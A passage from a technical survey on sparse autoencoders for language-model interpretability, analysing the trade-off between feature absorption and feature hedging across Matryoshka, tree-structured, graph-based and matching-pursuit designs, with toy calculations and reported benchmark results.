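When two goals conflict, the Pareto frontier is the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. SAE researchers often plot such frontiers for sparsity and reconstruction. A frontier for absorption and hedging would mean that the best designs can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A design off the frontier can still be changed to reduce one error without increasing the other, or to reduce both.

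### A weight for each level

Chanin and colleagues propose the balance Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies the loss of each level by its own coefficient β:

loss = Σ βₘ(‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ) + αL_aux, summed over all sizes m

If every weight β is 1, the model is a standard Matryoshka SAE. If every β except the outermost is 0, it is an ordinary SAE, which absorbs. At the other extreme, the inner levels are weighted so heavily that the outer levels don't affect the inner latents, which then hedge as much as a separate narrow SAE would. Chanin and colleagues produce this case, which they label β = ∞, by preventing the outer level's error from changing the inner latents.

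The two errors might cancel at an intermediate weight because they change the parent's encoder in opposite directions. In the running example, hedging adds some of the New York direction, f₂, to the encoder of the "city in the USA" latent, and absorption subtracts some.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on four orthogonal features. The parent was active on 25% of inputs, and each of three children was active on 15% of the inputs where the parent was. The SAE had four latents, with only the parent's latent in the inner level. The parent latent's encoder contained a negative amount of every child at β = 0 and a positive amount at β = ∞. At β = 0.25 these amounts roughly cancelled, and the SAE was close to perfect.

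Every SAE started training at the correct solution, partly so that the latents would stay in the same order for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that training stays near that solution when β is 0.25, but not that training would find it from a random start.

The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* applies a similar idea to choosing L0, the number of active latents. It combines a loss for an L0 that is too low with one for an L0 that is too high, which can recover the true features even when the correct L0 is unknown.

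### How the errors cancel

We can calculate the balance for the running example, with one latent in the inner level and two in total. Let v₁ be the value of the "city" latent on Chicago and v₂ its value on New York. The latent's encoder then contains f₁ with coefficient v₁ and f₂ with coefficient v₂ − v₁. Let its decoder be f₁ + df₂, where d is the amount of hedging.

As in the proof about absorption, we ignore biases and let the "New York" latent have a value of 1 and supply whatever the "city" latent leaves out. The outer level then reconstructs New York perfectly. The inner level has a squared error of (1 − v₂)² + (1 − v₂d)² on New York, and both levels have an error of (1 − v₁)² + (v₁d)² on Chicago. Adding the L1 penalties and setting the slopes with respect to v₁ and v₂ to zero gives:

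v₂ − v₁ = (d − λ/(2β)) / (1 + d²)

The d in the numerator comes from hedging and the λ/(2β) from absorption. Raising β increases d, because the inner level gains more from hedging. It also makes λ/(2β) smaller, because the inner level loses more from a hole in the parent's latent. The encoder is free of f₂ when:

d = λ/(2β)

Near this point, d is about βp₁₁ / ((1 + β)p₁₀ + βp₁₁), where p₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ is the probability of both features.

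If we choose λ so that children with a frequency of 15% balance at β = 0.25, as they did in the experiment, λ is about 0.017. The running example, in which New York accounts for 20% of the parent's inputs, then gives the following results, with New York's part measured relative to the parent's:

| β | New York's part in the encoder | New York's part in the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
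| 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ∞ | 0.24 | 0.24 |

For a single child, the encoder does not have to trade absorption against hedging, because the two are negative and positive values of the same number, which passes through zero as β rises.

The decoder does have a Pareto frontier. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged, so nothing cancels the hedging there, and some remains whenever β is above zero. Lowering β from 0.21 to 0.05 reduces the hedging from 0.04 to 0.01, but the "city" latent then loses 16% of its value on New York.

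Equal weights are not on the frontier in this example, because lowering β from 1 to 0.21 removes about two thirds of the hedging in the decoder and all of it in the encoder without causing absorption.

Weakening the sparsity penalty λ can also move the frontier. If λ is ten times smaller, the balance shifts to a β of about 0.06, where the decoder's hedging is only 0.014. In this example, lowering λ and β together could make both errors as small as desired. On a language model, a weaker penalty would also raise L0, which could cause other problems.

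### Children that differ in frequency

Real children of the same parent are unlikely to be equally common, so Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with children active on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. The best β they found by hand was about 0.17. At that value, the parent's latent still showed slight hedging on the most common child and slight absorption on the rarest.

The formula above explains this result. The absorption term, λ/(2β), is the same for every child, because both the saving in sparsity and the damage to the inner level are proportional to how often the child occurs. But hedging is greater for more common children. If we keep λ at 0.017 and treat each child separately, every child needs a different β:

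| Share of the parent's inputs with this child | β that balances this child | Child's part in the parent's encoder at β = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.10 | +0.09 |

The errors at β = 0.17 are still much smaller than those at either extreme. An ordinary SAE would absorb all three children completely, and an SAE with β = ∞ would mix in the most common child at about 0.62 times the size of the parent.

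### Whether a cancelled error still matters

An error that cancels during training does not remain in the finished encoder. If New York's part is zero, the "city" latent responds to New York exactly as it does to Chicago, so it detects American cities as a faithful latent would. This remains true if the SAE is later used on text where New York is more common.

Cancellation is less satisfactory for steering, because a small amount of New York remains in the decoder.

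An error on one child also doesn't correct an error on another. In the second toy model, the parent's latent is about 9% too strong when the most common child is present and about 5% too weak when the rarest is. Averaging these errors could give a value near zero even though the latent is wrong in both cases. A concept like "noun" might have hundreds of children, and such small errors could add up across them.

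β is also hard to choose because the right value depends on the penalty weight and the feature frequencies. In a toy model, researchers can look at the encoder and adjust β until the children disappear from it. They can't do this in a language model, so they have to choose β by its effect on benchmark scores.

### The experiment on Gemma

Chanin and colleagues trained balance Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b for 500 million tokens, using the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 40. Each SAE had five levels, ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents.

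They set the outermost level's weight to 1 and each other level's weight to a fixed multiplier times the weight of the next larger level, which left one number to tune instead of five separate weights. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. For each multiplier, they trained ten SAEs with different random seeds.

They used tests from SAEBench, including the two erasure tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They also tested how well single latents detect parts of speech, such as pronouns and plural nouns. The innermost levels should learn these very general concepts, and both errors should affect them strongly.

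A multiplier of about 0.75 gave the best overall results:

| Measure | Result at a multiplier of about 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Absorption of first letters | Still good |
| Feature splitting | Better than an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE |
| Detecting concepts with single latents | Better than both |
| TPP | Better than both |
| SCR | Worse than at higher multipliers |

TPP and SCR should measure the same thing, and Chanin and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why their results conflict. The conflict may come more from the tests than from the SAEs, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both tests unreliable. If so, the results for feature splitting and concept detection are better evidence that equal weights are not ideal.

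These results are consistent with less hedging, but the experiment didn't measure hedging. A lower multiplier also gives more weight to the full SAE's reconstruction, which could improve some scores for other reasons.

### Why several levels may help

At a multiplier of 0.75, the innermost level has a weight of about 0.32. This is close to the best β in the first toy model, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the toy SAE had only one inner level.

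With more levels, the total weight of the levels that lack the child's latent encourages hedging, and the total weight of the levels that include it discourages hedging. Dividing the first total by the second gives the equivalent of β in the two-level calculation. For a parent in the innermost level, this ratio depends on where the child gets its latent:

| Level where the child gets its latent | Weight of that level at multiplier 0.75 | Equivalent β at multiplier 0.75 | Equivalent β at multiplier 1 |
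|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 latents | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 8,192 latents | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 32,768 latents | 1 | 2.05 | 4 |

Rarer children usually get their latents later, so they have a higher equivalent β, which is what they need according to the toy calculation. Several levels may therefore balance children of different frequencies better than the single inner level in the toy model, even though each level still has only one weight. But the match would have to be good for thousands of features at once, and BatchTopK SAEs have no λ, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

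The calculation also shows that changing the weights can't help when a child has no latent anywhere in the SAE. Every level then pushes the parent toward hedging on that child, and no absorption can cancel the effect.

### An earlier test with a different result

Bussmann and colleagues had already tried giving the inner levels less weight and decided against it. They compared two versions of a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents and three levels, containing 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents. One version weighted the levels equally, and the other used weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

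The language model predicted text better from the second version's reconstructions than from the first's, and about as well as from those of a BatchTopK SAE. But the second version did worse on absorption and SCR. The researchers concluded that equal weights were important for feature quality, especially since they expected the difference in text prediction to disappear with more training. Both versions were trained on only 200 million tokens.

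The two studies may be compatible. The smallest level in this test had about 16,000 latents, compared with 128 in Chanin and colleagues' experiment. A level that wide should hedge much less, so lowering its weight removes less hedging and mainly allows more absorption. In both studies, SCR was better with more weight on the inner levels.

The best weights therefore probably depend on the sizes of the levels, and a multiplier of 0.75 may not suit other Matryoshka SAEs.

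### The argument for a frontier

The case that Matryoshka SAEs can't avoid both errors rests on five premises:

1. The language model has parent and child features.
2. At least one level of the SAE has a latent for a parent but not for its child.
3. The loss squares the reconstruction error, so that level can lower its loss by mixing some of the child into the parent's latent.
4. Sparsity pressure rewards the full SAE for silencing the parent's latent when the child's latent is active.
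5. All features in a level share one weight.

If all five are true, lowering the inner weights reduces hedging but encourages absorption. The weight that balances one child would then generally be wrong for another. *Feature Hedging: Another Way Correlated Features Break SAEs* (2025), a post that preceded the paper, says the opposite effects of width make it "particularly challenging" to solve both problems together.

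The first two premises are hard to dispute, since hierarchies are common and a Matryoshka SAE depends on small inner levels. But the other three describe choices a designer can change.

A different reconstruction loss, for example, might not reward hedging. Sparsity pressure might not reward absorption if the SAE's fixed budget is large enough for both latents. Even a very small weight on the inner level would then favour a parent latent without holes, while causing almost no hedging.

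This suggests combining a high L0 with a low multiplier. Chanin and colleagues kept L0 at 40 in their experiment, far below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated to be right for the same layer. A multiplier as high as 0.75 may have been necessary partly because L0 was so low.

Even if all five premises hold, they imply only that some error remains, which may be small. The second toy model has hierarchy, a narrow inner level, squared error, sparsity pressure and one weight, and its remaining errors are slight. The argument therefore describes a trade-off within one family of designs and doesn't prove that every SAE must make one of the two errors. The toy calculation also suggests that standard Matryoshka SAEs aren't on that family's Pareto frontier.

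### The missing measurements

To establish a frontier for language models, researchers would need to train many kinds of SAEs, measure absorption and hedging in each, and show that no design does better on both. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, even for a single design.

The existing measurements of absorption and hedging come from separate experiments. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging degree in L1 and BatchTopK SAEs and absorption in balance Matryoshka SAEs, but didn't report both measures for either group. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with width in another set of SAEs. These results suggest a trade-off when the width changes, but they can't show how much hedging increases for a given reduction in absorption.

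*HiPACE* comes closest to measuring both errors together. For each of 50 families of nouns, it selected the latent that was most often the strongest on words from that family. It then scored these latents for absorption and hedging and found a correlation of −0.47 between the two scores. Latents with more hedging tended to have less absorption, which looks like a trade-off.

However, HiPACE doesn't use either term in its original sense. Its hedging score is one minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder, so a purely hedging latent would score close to zero. The correlation also compares latents within one SAE, so it can't show what happens when the SAE's design changes. The reported figures are inconsistent too, since HiPACE gives a median hedging score of 0.014, but its median cosine similarity of 0.94 implies a score of 0.06.

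Part of the problem is that researchers can't easily measure hedging without training an SAE further. The post that preceded *Feature Hedging* notes that this makes it hard to design SAEs that hedge less.

The hedging degree is also harder to interpret for Matryoshka SAEs. The obvious way to extend one is to add the new latents to the outermost level, but the inner levels would still lack them. The pressure on the inner latents to hedge would barely drop, so they might hardly change, and the hedging degree could be low even if they hedged heavily. A fairer test would add latents to the inner levels or measure each level separately.

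A better measure would also help with the limitation of one weight per level. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate balance coefficient for each latent, or finding another way to adjust how each outer latent affects each inner one, but they leave this to future work. No published work seems to have tested this on a language model.

Per-latent weights would be harder to implement than weights for whole levels. All the latents in a level contribute to a single reconstruction error, so the loss has no separate term for each latent that a designer could weight. The toy calculation also suggests that one weight per parent would not be enough, because a common child and a rare child of the same parent need different weights. The SAE would need a weight for each parent-child pair, and the training procedure would have to identify those pairs while the SAE is still learning the latents.

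## Do explicit trees and step-by-step encoders avoid both?

A Matryoshka SAE places some latents in smaller levels than others, but it doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. Several later designs link individual latents, so that training can treat "New York" as a child of "city in the USA". Another design replaces the encoder with one that picks latents one at a time. Most of the linked designs absorb less than a plain SAE on language models. None of the papers that introduced these designs seems to have measured hedging, so we have to rely on small calculations there.

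### A gate between parent and child

The Tree SAE divides its latents into layers (layers of the dictionary, not of the language model). It assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always on. A latent can fire only if its parent fires:

z_child = the encoder's value if z_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss is nested, as in a Matryoshka SAE, with one reconstruction error after each layer. Each layer also has its own TopK budget.

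Suppose that the "city" latent is in the first layer and the "New York" latent is its child in the second. If we ignore biases and add up the errors after both layers, the total for New York depends on how far absorption has gone:

| Value of the "city" latent on New York | Error in a Matryoshka SAE | Error in a Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faithful) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (full absorption) | 2 | 4 |

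If the "city" latent is inactive, the gate turns off "New York" too. The SAE then outputs nothing for f₁ + f₂ and has an error of 2 after each layer. Absorption usually benefits a TopK SAE because turning off the parent makes room for another active latent. The gate removes this benefit because turning off the parent also turns off the child.

The gate depends only on whether the parent's value is above zero, so a "city" latent with a value of 0.01 would keep it open. The gate alone would therefore allow almost complete absorption. The error after the first layer discourages the intermediate cases, just as in a Matryoshka SAE.

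The gate also protects only assigned parent-child pairs. A latent for "short" could belong under both "starts with S" and "adjective", but it can have only one parent. If training puts it under "adjective", the gate does nothing to stop it from absorbing "starts with S". A latent directly under the root has no effective gate.

### How training assigns the children

A fixed tree would leave some children under parents that rarely fire, and those children would never learn anything. The Tree SAE therefore reassigns children during training, every 3,000 steps at first and less often later. For each parent, it adds up the training loss on the inputs where that parent fires. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent with the most loss per child. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 4, the first gets three of four children.

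Reassignment moves only those children that have not fired for more than 10 million tokens. Halfway through training, it moves the remaining silent latents to the root, where they can fire freely. In a four-layer SAE, reassignment cut the share of dead latents in one layer from 8% to almost zero, although *Tree SAE* still lists dead latents as a weakness of the design.

This procedure gives more children to parents whose inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, without comparing meanings. The loss determines what each child learns.

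### False parents

Earlier work identified parents by activation coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the parent also fires. If "New York" never fires without "city in the USA", the coverage is 100%. *Tree SAE* shows two ways this test matches children with unrelated parents.

The first is a parent that fires very often. One such latent fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but its decoder was close to the first principal component of the activations. Many specific latents had perfect coverage with it.

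The second is a parent latent that fires weakly on unrelated words. A latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", had perfect coverage with two more specific time latents, but also with a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat". On those words, the time latent's activation was low and apparently accidental.

This time latent came from a Tree SAE, and the gate may make such pairs more likely. If training places a political latent under a time latent, the SAE can keep the political latent usable by learning to activate the time latent weakly on political words.

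Coverage can miss real pairs too. In a fully absorbing SAE, the "city" latent never fires on New York, so its coverage of the "New York" latent is zero.

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It trains a linear probe to recognize the inputs on which the child fires, and treats the probe's direction, p, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is the smaller of two cosine similarities:

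score = min(p · d_child, p · d_parent)

Here d_child and d_parent are the unit-length decoder directions. The political latent fails this test because the time latent's decoder barely points towards political concepts.

The condition filters out accidental pairs, but it can favour hedging. In the running example, f₂ alone distinguishes New York from everything else, so a probe might learn the direction f₂. A faithful parent, f₁, would then have a similarity of 0 with the probe, while a hedged parent, f₁ + 0.12f₂, would have a similarity of 0.12. If the probe learns f₁ + f₂ instead, hedging raises the parent's similarity with it from 0.71 to 0.79.

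*Tree SAE* also argues mathematically that the gate and the nested loss pull the parent's decoder towards the child's concept. The paper presents this as an advantage, but a parent pulled this way is hedged. The argument covers only inputs where the child's concept is present, and it doesn't rule out the parent learning that concept outright.

### What the Tree SAE achieves

The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, 500 million training tokens and L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAEs had two or four layers, with budgets copied from the average number of active latents in each level of matching Matryoshka SAEs. These were the results:

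| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Tree and Matryoshka SAEs similar, both better than TopK; Matching Pursuit clearly worse than TopK |
| Overlap between decoder directions | Matryoshka slightly lower than Tree; both much lower than the others |
| Reconstruction | Matching Pursuit best, followed by Tree, then Matryoshka and TopK |
| Valid parent-child pairs | Tree well ahead |

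For the last row, *Tree SAE* sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a pair as valid if both decoders were among the five most similar to the child's probe. The tree also contained pairs that failed this test.

The gate seems to add little protection against absorption beyond what the nested loss provides. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did better on absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but with 49,000 the two were roughly level. The gain in reconstruction is clearer, possibly because the gate makes a child's task easier. The "New York" encoder only has to separate New York from other American cities, because the gate already excludes everything else.

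The gate doesn't prevent hedging. A hedged "city" latent fires on every American city, so the gate is open whenever "New York" should fire, and the calculation is the same as for a Matryoshka SAE. With two layers of equal weight and no sparsity penalty, the best "city" latent contains New York's direction at 0.12 times the size of the city direction.

The first layer of the four-layer SAE had 1,536 latents. Plain SAEs of that width hedged heavily in Chanin and colleagues' experiments, although on a different model. Overlap between decoder directions can't replace a hedging test, because absorption and duplication also increase it.

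### Small dictionaries under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small dictionary to every latent of a TopK SAE. In one of the paper's SAEs, the dictionary attached to a general marriage latent included sublatents for "divorce", "engagement" and "marriage". The design is based on earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general direction plus a refinement, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

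For each input, the SAE first selects its 32 strongest general latents. Only the dictionaries attached to those 32 run, and each contributes one of its 16 or 64 sublatents. The attached dictionaries work in a space of only four or eight dimensions, so they add little computation. Apart from some small penalty terms, the loss is:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + 0.1‖a − â_general‖²

The second term measures how well the general latents reconstruct the activation on their own. It keeps them meaningful, so that they don't just switch their dictionaries on and off.

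This structure blocks full absorption between a general latent and its own sublatents, for the same reason as in the Tree SAE. If "city in the USA" is inactive, its "New York" sublatent can't activate. But the general latents form an ordinary TopK SAE, with up to about 16,000 latents in the examples that Muchane and colleagues show. If one of these general latents learns "New York", it can still absorb "city in the USA". The attached dictionaries may make this less likely, since the SAE can store specific concepts more efficiently there.

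Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages. First-letter absorption was lower than in standard SAEs and rose more slowly with width, and reconstruction was better. With 64 sublatents per latent, the design matched a standard SAE that needed four times the computation.

They also looked for latents that duplicate a concept in several languages, such as one for an English full stop and another for a French one. They translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE. The other five language pairs showed a similar improvement. So the general latents do seem more general, although the sets still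 differed a lot.

The weight of 0.1 should keep hedging low, at least for children that have a sublatent. In the running example, the "city" latent would contain New York's direction at only 0.02 times the size of the city direction, compared with 0.12 at equal weights. For a city without a sublatent, both terms of the loss favour hedging, and the figure returns to 0.24, as in a one-latent SAE. Sixteen sublatents can't cover every American city, so the latent for a general concept with hundreds of children would still hedge on most of them. Muchane and colleagues didn't test this.

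### A forest of separate SAEs

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as evidence of the model's own hierarchy, which they think an SAE should record. To build their Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder (HSAE), they train four JumpReLU SAEs together, ranging from 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and link each latent to a parent in the next smaller SAE.

Each SAE has its own reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty. Two additions tie the SAEs together:

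- A structural loss, with a weight of 0.01, penalizes the squared difference between a parent's output and the sum of its children's outputs.
- During training, the SAE occasionally replaces a parent's output with the sum of its children's outputs, at a rate of 5%.

Every 5,000 steps, each latent moves to the parent with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches stay without a parent, since not every concept belongs to a hierarchy.

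Suppose the smaller SAE has one latent and the larger one has two. The larger SAE can still show absorption, with one latent for New York (f₁ + f₂) and one for all other American cities (f₁). Neither addition discourages this, because the two outputs still add up to the right activation on every input. But a user who wants a general "city" latent that also fires on New York can find it in the smaller SAE.

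That general latent probably hedges. It belongs to a separate narrow SAE, and training on that SAE's own loss pushes the latent towards a New York component of 0.24. Sharing latents with a larger level would reduce this component, but the narrow SAE doesn't share any. The structural loss doesn't help. If the children reconstruct the activation perfectly, matching the sum of their outputs is the same as reconstructing the activation, so the hedged solution is the same. Luo and colleagues found that their SAEs matched standard ones on reconstruction and interpretability, but this is little evidence about hedging, because hedging improves a narrow SAE's reconstruction.

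### Latents with several parents

A tree gives each latent at most one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE), which allows several. In one of the paper's SAEs, a latent for an appellant in a lawsuit had three parents: one for appeals, one for words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and one for the parties to a case. All three fired on 91% of the inputs where the child did. The child fired on 99% of the inputs where all three parents did, but on no more than 38% of the inputs where any single parent did.

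The AG-SAE repeats a cycle. It proposes a set of parents for each latent, trains the SAE with a loss that favours those relations, repairs some of the latents and then chooses all the parents again. The repair step directly reverses absorption. It splits the child's decoder direction into a part along its parents' directions and a remainder r:

d_child = δ · d_parent + r, for a single parent

The child keeps r, and the parent's value rises by δ times the child's value, so the reconstruction doesn't change. In the fully absorbing SAE of the running example, the "New York" latent decodes to f₁ + f₂, so δ is 1 and r is f₂. The "city" latent's value on New York rises from 0 to 1, which gives the faithful SAE.

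Shen and colleagues applied this repair once to a finished SAE. The average absorption score fell from 42% to 28%, and full absorption fell from 39% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0.

The method finds a parent only if the parent fires on a sufficient share of the child's activations. A completely absorbed parent never does, so the method can repair only pairs in which the parent still fires on some of the child's activations. This may be one reason so much absorption remained.

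The repair also leaves the parent's decoder unchanged, so a hedged parent stays hedged. It can even distort a good child. If the parent's decoder is f₁ + ¼f₂ and the child's is f₂, the repair removes their overlap as if it were absorption. The child's decoder becomes about 0.94f₂ − 0.24f₁, so the "New York" latent now subtracts some of "city in the USA". Another step adds latents where the SAE's errors show a persistent pattern, which could reduce hedging on missing features. But in the two cycles the paper gives figures for, this step added only 161 and 12 latents to a dictionary of about 30,000.

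### A comparison on one model

Shen and colleagues also trained the competing designs on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2b, with similar dictionaries and the same amount of data:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Absorption | Valid parent-child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BatchTopK | 50 | 66.8% | 51.4% | 41% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 68.0% | 12.7% | 22–25% |
| HSAE | 50 | 66.5% | 10.2% | 51% |
| AG-SAE | 50 | 67.0% | 9.2% | 70% |
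| Tree SAE | 41 | 66.3% | 5.1% | 19% |

All four structured designs showed far less absorption than the plain SAE, and they differed little from each other by comparison. A Matryoshka SAE gets most of this reduction without any explicit links.

The Tree SAE had the least absorption but also a lower L0. Shen and colleagues think the lower L0 helped its score, but in other experiments absorption usually got worse as L0 fell, so the Tree SAE's advantage may be real.

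*Tree SAE* reports far more valid pairs in Tree SAEs than in other designs, but in the last column Tree SAEs have the fewest. The two papers use different tests. Shen and colleagues count a pair as valid if the relation holds on new text, the child improves reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, and a language model judges that the labels fit. The first two criteria resemble those the AG-SAE uses to choose its own pairs, and the test in *Tree SAE* similarly resembles the principle behind the Tree SAE. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers have not agreed on the requirements for a meaningful hierarchy of features.

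A test by Shen and colleagues is more useful because it doesn't depend on the choice of pairs. For each first letter, they switched off the best latent and measured how much the model's score for that letter fell. The average drop was 3.9 for the AG-SAE and 3.2 for a plain SAE. Less absorption in the AG-SAE could explain the difference.

They also ran a small test with 24 known features, a third of which had two parents. The AG-SAE and a plain SAE both recovered all 24, the HSAE 23, the Matryoshka SAE 19 and the Tree SAE only 10. The plain SAE's score fits the argument that it gains little from absorption if its budget covers all the active features. The Tree SAE's score suggests that a rigid tree can do harm when the real structure isn't a tree.

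### Choosing latents one at a time

In all these designs, an encoder calculates the latents' values directly from the activation. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses latents in sequence, and each choice depends on what the earlier ones have left unexplained. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted the method from signal processing. The encoder works as follows:

1. Subtract the bias from the activation and call the result the residual.
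2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Use that dot product as the latent's value, and subtract the value times the direction from the residual.
4. Repeat until the residual is small, the choice of latents stops changing or the steps run out.

The encoder and decoder use the same directions. If these have unit length, the residual after each step is orthogonal to the direction of the latent just chosen.

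Costa and colleagues argue that step-by-step encoding suits hierarchies. They expect a child's direction to be orthogonal to its parent's, while siblings' directions may overlap. Once the encoder has chosen "city in the USA" for New York and subtracted it, the encoder is left with the part of the activation that this feature can't explain. In their synthetic test, the method recovered a small tree without absorption as long as siblings didn't overlap too much. On four image models, it reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same L0.

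The running example shows why absorption can still occur. Here are the encoder's choices with a faithful and an absorbing dictionary:

| Dictionary | Chicago (f₁) | New York (f₁ + f₂) |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | f₁ | f₁ and f₂, in either order |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | f₁ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |

With the absorbing dictionary, New York has a dot product of 1 with the first latent, "city", and 1.41 with the second. The encoder therefore picks the second latent and subtracts it. This leaves no residual, so the "city" latent does not activate.

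Sharing weights between encoder and decoder prevented absorption in toy models of ordinary SAEs, but it doesn't here, because the subtraction stops the parent latent from activating.

Both dictionaries reconstruct New York perfectly, but the absorbing one needs only one step, while the faithful one needs two. If the number of steps is limited, the saved step can go to another feature. The synthetic test of Costa and colleagues didn't limit the number of steps, so the encoder kept going until it had explained almost everything. Saving a step therefore made little difference, which may be why absorption didn't appear.

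One of their results on image models is ambiguous for a similar reason. The dictionaries contained many overlapping directions, but the latents that fired together overlapped less than in other SAEs. They took this as a sign that the encoder follows the hierarchy, but absorption would produce the same pattern, because the two absorbing latents in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and never fire together.

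### Matching Pursuit on language models

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained three matching pursuit SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on 300 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Two could vary the number of steps and averaged an L0 of about 85 and 265, respectively. The third always took 85 steps. Chanin compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same width, training data and L0.

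The Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the Matryoshka SAEs the worst. The order was reversed for absorption, where Matching Pursuit did much worse than even the plain SAEs. Matching Pursuit also did worst at detecting concepts on more than 140 datasets, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. Chanin suggests that the more flexible encoder makes better use of absorption to improve reconstruction, which fits the example above.

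Chanin doesn't consider these trials a rigorous analysis, but *Tree SAE* found the same combination of good reconstruction and high absorption on GPT-2 small. Costa and colleagues describe their design as a tool for studying a particular kind of structure and don't claim that it is a better general-purpose SAE. They also warn that choosing the best latent at each step doesn't guarantee the best combination.

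Step-by-step encoders are also slow, because each step takes as much computation as the whole encoder of an ordinary SAE. SAEs with a variable number of steps took about a day to train, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE, and could take more than 100 hours without limits on the steps. The erasure tests in SAEBench might have given some indirect evidence about hedging, but they were too slow to run.

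Matching Pursuit does not prevent hedging. With a single latent, it computes the same thing as the tied one-latent SAE, so its "city" latent hedges to the same extent. Chanin suggests combining Matching Pursuit with Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, but training would still favor hedging in the inner levels of such an SAE.

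## Can a different loss remove the causes?

Nesting, level weights and trees leave both causes in place, since squared error still rewards hedging and sparsity pressure still rewards absorption. Researchers have tried to address the causes more directly by changing the loss, replacing squared error to prevent hedging and adding penalties against absorption. On language models, the penalties reduced absorption, but replacing squared error made no visible difference.

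### Error without the square

When Chanin's team first described hedging, they also tried replacing the squared error with the unsquared error, ‖a − â‖, which is the distance between an activation and its reconstruction.

Squared and unsquared error differ in the same way as a mean and a median. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean, 0.2, minimizes the total squared distance, while the median, 0, minimizes the total distance. The running example is similar, because one in five mentions of an American city is New York and the other four contain no f₂.

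Take the tied SAE with one latent again, tilted from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ of up to 45°. The distance is sin θ for Chicago and cos θ − sin θ for New York, so the average is:

U(θ) = p₁₀ sin θ + p₁₁(cos θ − sin θ)

A small tilt adds about p₁₀θ to the loss on Chicago and removes about p₁₁θ from the loss on New York. With squared error, the cost was proportional to θ² and the gain to θ, so some tilt always paid off. Now both are proportional to θ, and the faithful latent is a minimum whenever the parent occurs alone more often than with the child. In the running example, it has the lowest loss:

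| Latent | Squared error | Unsquared error |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, f₁ | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Hedged, f₁ + 0.24f₂ | 0.038 | 0.083 |
| Equal mixture, f₁ + f₂ | 0.100 | 0.141 |

The same reasoning applies to the decoder bias. If a missing feature occurs on 20% of inputs, squared error adds 0.2 of the feature to the bias, while unsquared error adds none.

### Why snap loss begins with squared error

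The unsquared loss can also have a minimum at the equal mixture, which reconstructs New York perfectly. Which minima exist depends on how often the parent occurs alone, compared with how often it occurs with the child:

| Parent alone, relative to parent with child | Minima of the unsquared loss |
|---|---|
| More than 2 times as often | Faithful latent only |
| 1.41 to 2 times | Both, faithful latent lower |
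| 1 to 1.41 times | Both, equal mixture lower |
| Less often | Equal mixture only |

Chanin's team plotted the loss for a parent that occurs alone on 35% of inputs and with its child on 20%. The faithful latent had the lowest unsquared loss, but training could get stuck at the equal mixture. Squared error had a single minimum, at an angle of about 24°, which is wrong but fairly close to the faithful latent.

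Snap loss starts training with squared error, which brings the latent near the true feature, and then switches to unsquared error, which should "snap" it into place. From 24°, the unsquared loss slopes down towards the faithful latent. By the formulas above, this works for one latent and one child if the parent occurs alone more than 1.5 times as often as with the child.

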